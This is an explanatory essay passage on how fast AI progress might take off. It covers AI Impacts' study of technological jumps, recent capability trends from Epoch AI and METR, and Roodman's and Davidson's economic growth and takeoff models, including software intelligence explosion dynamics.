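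One argument for a sudden jump is that software is easy to copy. A developer with one human-level system could soon run a huge number of them, which would seem to increase the world's total intelligence abruptly. AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump only if one has already happened.

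Intelligence might instead depend on one simple algorithm, whose discovery would make a great difference at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps have still been rare. Another argument is that a modest increase in brain size made humans far more capable than other apes. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would have used it long before they reached AGI. It answers the chimpanzee analogy much as Christiano does.

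The argument that uneven skills could cause abrupt progress is harder to dismiss. By the time a driverless car is safe enough to replace a human driver, it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety could improve abruptly. AI Impacts replies that when a technology can do only part of a task, people usually combine it with their own skills first, as drivers do with computer navigation. But it concedes that this doesn't always work, since a human driver can't make use of the fast reactions of a computer with poor judgment.

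A related worry is that steady technical progress could cross a threshold where its value suddenly rises, as happened when aircraft became able to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. This argument holds only if manufacturers can foresee the threshold and know roughly how to reach it.

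For AI, the obvious threshold is the point where it becomes slightly better than people. AI Impacts doubts that any such point exists, because people differ so much in skill. Grace told Filan that chess programs took something like 50 years to go from amateur to superhuman play. Chess is a narrow task, though, and most of that progress came when computers were much less powerful and fewer people worked on AI.

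AI Impacts gives a shorter answer to the argument that AI will improve itself. It says that feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, so someone would need to show that this one is exceptional, perhaps with a quantitative model. Grace was more careful in 2021, saying that a strong intelligence explosion would be too strange to rule out simply from the record of other technologies. The study was mainly about what happens before such an explosion, and whether AI's ability to do AI research is likely to go from poor to very good without much in between.

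In most of its replies, AI Impacts argues that many technologies share some feature of AI, and that because jumps are rare, the feature does not often cause them. These replies all depend on a low starting estimate of how common jumps are, which in 2018 rested on about five verified jumps of more than ten years and several likely ones. The finished study found ten robust jumps of more than a century, not counting smaller ones, and Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. This weakens the replies somewhat but gives no new reason to think AI is special.

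### Has the world economy ever failed Christiano's test?

Christiano's doubling test can also be applied to the past by replacing its four-year and one-year periods with longer ones. If growth was gradual, output should have completed a doubling in 4n years or less before it first doubled in n years.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. At the growth rate just before that period, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

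The older exception roughly coincides with the start of farming, but the industrial revolution passed the test. This agrees with Hanson's fitted curves, in which the change to farming was abrupt and the change to industry was drawn out. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both analyses use De Long's sparse estimates of ancient output. A takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one would probably have a precedent, but two transitions are far too few to estimate how likely it is.

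### How smoothly has AI itself improved?

The original study included two measures of AI, and neither showed a jump of more than ten years' progress. The best chess programs improved steadily between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, though only two earlier years of results were available for comparison. Ten years is a high threshold for such a fast-moving field. The study would not have counted a three-year jump in general AI ability, though a jump of that size could upset most plans for managing AI.

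Newer data cover a much wider range of abilities. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Epoch AI found that progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

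The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Progress sped up, but the overall score did not make a large jump. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 6 points more than o1-mini did three months earlier. That counts as a jump of about six months under AI Impacts' formula, based on the old rate of 8 points a year.

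In AI Impacts' historical data, 15 trends had an abrupt change of pace, and 14 of those also had a jump at the same time. So far, AI progress has sped up without a jump of comparable size, which is better evidence for Hanson's view of lumpiness than chess alone.

Epoch AI warns that its scores from before 2023, which help set the slower rate, are highly uncertain. The size of a point also depends on how the index combines its benchmarks, so equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. METR's measure is only a partly independent check, because it and the index both rely on tests with clear answers, which AI may find easier than messier work. A smooth average can also hide a threshold. Aircraft improved steadily, for example, but this had little effect on the Atlantic record until 1919.

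The trend has followed a straight line since 2024, but it may not continue to do so. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and thought there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the basis for that judgment.

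## How did Open Philanthropy's models use Hanson's economics, and where do they depart from it?

How long AI progress stays on its recent trend depends partly on what happens when AI does AI research. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, built growth models relevant to this question. David Roodman modeled the long history of economic growth, and Tom Davidson modeled how AI might speed it up. Both cite Hanson but took different ideas from him.

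### One curve in place of separate modes

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, names Hanson's paper on growth modes as an influence, along with a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. The two didn't count equally. In his technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls Hanson's approach "sui generis" and says that Kremer and the demographer Ronald Lee most influenced his own modeling. Like Hanson, he studied output over many thousands of years, but he replaced the separate modes with a single curve. In its simplest form,

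growth rate = s · yᴮ

where y is the world's yearly output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the economy grows at a fixed rate. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, because it has more people and resources to produce new ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data running from 10,000 BC to 2019. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%.

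Since each doubling takes less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite period. Roodman's full model adds random shocks, so that a plague, for example, can set an economy back for centuries. Output still almost always reaches infinity. The median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman reads this as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse, rather than as a literal forecast. An earlier projection of this kind is a reason not to trust the date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the trend in world population and got infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth peaked in 1968.

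Roodman points out that an endless series of Hanson's modes would also reach infinity in a finite time, because each mode runs so much faster than the last. The two models differ mainly in how growth speeds up along the way, and on that point Roodman's own test favors Hanson. Roodman fitted his model to the data before a given date and checked how well it predicted the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the early industrial revolution. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. His model has also predicted too much growth since 1990.

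*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) weighs the smooth curve against step changes such as Hanson's. In favor of the curve, Davidson cites Kremer's comparison of five long-isolated regions. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as expected if more people produce more ideas. But five regions are a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. The ancient data can't settle the matter because they are consistent with roughly constant growth from 5000 BC to 1600.

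Davidson gives more weight to the smooth mechanism, with an important change. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. Then richer families began having fewer children, which broke the loop, and income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily ever since. AI could restore the loop if firms could use output to build machines that do the work of people. Hanson's 2001 paper on machine intelligence makes a similar argument, and Davidson lists it among the works he studied most closely.

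Tom Davidson is more cautious than Hanson about the next growth mode because he considers two or three past transitions too few to predict its date or speed. But he adds that anyone who accepts that growth has risen in steps would need a reason to rule out another step. He gave a more than 10% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year by 2100. When he adjusted Roodman's model to start from the actual growth rate of about 3%, instead of the 7% the model predicted for 2020, the median date for reaching 30% moved from 2043 to 2082.

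### From a fifth of the work to all of it

None of this establishes how long the change would take once AI became useful. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, roughly a tenth of the total when he wrote, if businesses used it wherever it was profitable.

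The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run,

effective compute = money spent × computing power per dollar × efficiency of the software

Halving the computing power an algorithm needs therefore counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggest a gap of only about 100 times, but they treat intelligence as a single scale. AI is much better at some tasks than others, so it might do a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest.

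At the pace that human investment alone would sustain, about half a factor of ten each year, a simple calculation gives eight years to cross the gap. The full model includes more obstacles and gives about 12. Both figures already assume that investors have recognized AI's potential and are spending much more on chips, research and training, which the model expects once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. They leave out what AI itself contributes. Two feedback loops from automation shorten the 12 years to about five:

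- **Output.** AI makes the wider economy grow faster, which provides more money for chips and training runs.
- **Research.** AI takes over more of the work of improving chips and software, which produces AI that can take over more of that work.

The effect of partial automation depends on the tasks that remain. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the others, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). Automating half the tasks at least doubles output. Running many more AIs on the automated half raises output further, but the human half limits the gain. Under Davidson's preferred assumptions, the total gain can't exceed eightfold. He estimated that automating a fifth of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

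Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with a tenth of takeoffs shorter than 0.8 years and a tenth longer than 12.5. These figures leave out delays in putting AI to use. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of the report, Davidson guessed that controllable AI would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%, even if it went from being able to do 20% to being able to do more than 95% in three years.

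A three-year takeoff can still be gradual. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much lower than the one just before it. Davidson agrees with Christiano that progress will probably be continuous, but says it could also be very fast.

### Measuring takeoff by successive doublings

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* turns Christiano's doubling test into a scale by dividing the time the economy took to double by the time the next doubling took. Christiano's definition compares a four-year doubling with a one-year doubling, so Davidson calls ratios of four or more fast and ratios of two or less slow. He calculated the historical ratios from Roodman's data.

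| Doubling ending around | Ratio to the doubling before | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| 3000 BC | – | 1,293 |
| 2000 BC | 1.3 | 1,014 |
| 1000 BC | 0.9 | 1,081 |
| 500 BC | 2.3 | 480 |
| 200 BC | 1.0 | 493 |
| 1100 | 0.5 | 1,055 |
| 1500 | 2.0 | 539 |
| 1820 | 2.4 | 223 |
| 1870 | 2.7 | 83 |
| 1913 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 1940 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 1962 | 1.2 | 26 |
| 1977 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2000 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 2019 | 1.2 | 19 |

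No ratio in the table reached three, even during the industrial revolution, though the table starts too late to include the arrival of farming. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four during an AI takeoff, followed by ratios slightly below two. He put the chance of a ratio above eight at more than 20%. Using round figures from Hanson's growth modes, an economy that went straight from doubling every 15 years to doubling every 55 days would have a ratio of about 100.

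In the model's median results, output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. By a rough interpolation, this narrowly counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's definition, because the first four-year doubling ends a few months after the first one-year doubling begins. Delays in adopting AI could change that result.

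### How much of this is Hanson's?

In a note to the 2023 summary, Davidson says that his model of automation is "perhaps most similar to Hanson (2000)". He probably means the paper on machine intelligence, usually dated 2001, because the growth-modes paper of 2000 has no model of automation. But he credits many of the core ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI and economic growth. The model's technical documentation, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, traces its parts to Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of the computing power needed for advanced AI and to economic models of automation such as one by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Davidson clearly knew Hanson's model well, but this evidence doesn't show that he built his own from it.

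In Davidson's model, AI automates one task after another, much as computers take over jobs in order of difficulty in Hanson's paper. The two differ more on the route to advanced AI. Hanson expected emulations of human brains, while Davidson assumes that developers will get there by improving and enlarging current machine-learning systems.

The models also differ in how computers improve. In Hanson's basic version, the price of computers falls at a fixed rate, so replacing workers raises growth to a much higher level, where it stays. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up the research that improves computers and software, so growth can keep accelerating. Yudkowsky had made this feedback loop central to his case against Hanson, and Davidson presents his model partly as a way to quantify the argument in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Open Philanthropy's work therefore draws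 on both sides of the 2008 debate.

### When the loop fits inside one laboratory

Hanson's model assumes that everyone can buy computers at the same price, which spreads the gains. But a laboratory with enough chips could use its own AI to write better algorithms, run more or better AI on the same chips, and repeat the process before selling anything. Researchers call accelerating progress of this kind a software intelligence explosion. In 2023 Davidson thought one was more likely than not once AI could do all cognitive work. He expected the first doubling of software efficiency after that point to take a month or less.

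Whether the process accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let R be all the research done so far and S the efficiency of the software. If each doubling of R gives r doublings of S, then

S = Rʳ

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The amount of research done each month is then proportional to S, so R grows at a percentage rate proportional to

S / R = Rʳ⁻¹

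As research accumulates, this rate rises if r is greater than 1 and falls if r is less than 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one month and a rival laboratory starts the same process three months later without copying anything from the leader.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 11% shorter | 19% longer |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 6.3 months | 25 months |
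| Time for the tenth doubling alone | 11 days | 4.8 months |
| Leader's advantage when the rival starts | 11-fold | 6-fold |
| Leader's advantage after its own ten doublings | 72-fold | 1.5-fold |

With r at 0.8, software still improves a thousandfold in about two years, but the rival nearly catches up. With r at 1.2, a three-month lead becomes enormous. This makes part of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky precise. Hanson's observation that ideas leak between firms still matters, because a rival that can copy the leader's algorithms doesn't have to repeat the research. But ideas would have to leak fast enough to keep up with a laboratory that makes years' worth of progress in weeks.

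In 2023, Davidson estimated r at about 1.25, only slightly above the threshold, using what he called a shaky estimate of research spending. He deliberately assumed that software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields showed it doubling every one or two. Faster past progress would imply a higher r. On the other hand, ideas may be much harder to find by the time AI can do all the research. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the pace of research, because they duplicate work and some steps have to wait for others.

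### Chips, experiments and the wider economy

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a software explosion by definition adds no chips. Suppose the pace of research depends on AI labor raised to the power a, multiplied by a fixed supply of computing power for experiments raised to the power 1 − a. Research then accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.25, a must exceed 0.8, so progress slows if the exponent on computing power is more than 0.2. Davidson's model is stricter in one respect, because a shortage of experiments can cap the pace of research however many AI researchers there are. Better algorithms might relax the limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs.

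Time is also a constraint because some training runs last months and researchers may need the results before they can continue. Even with these obstacles, Davidson expected superintelligence within a year of AI becoming able to do all cognitive work, unless people chose to slow down.

If software alone fell short of the threshold, progress in chips could make up the difference. In April 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a model that treats such connections as a network. Davidson had earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative hardware research gives about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Even with r at 0.8 for software, doubling both kinds of research would yield 5.8 doublings of effective compute, far more than the one needed for acceleration.

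That loop would be slower, because it requires designing chips, building factories and running physical experiments. It would also involve many suppliers and countries, as Hanson would expect. A takeoff that needs better chips is therefore much harder for one laboratory to keep to itself than one that needs only better code.
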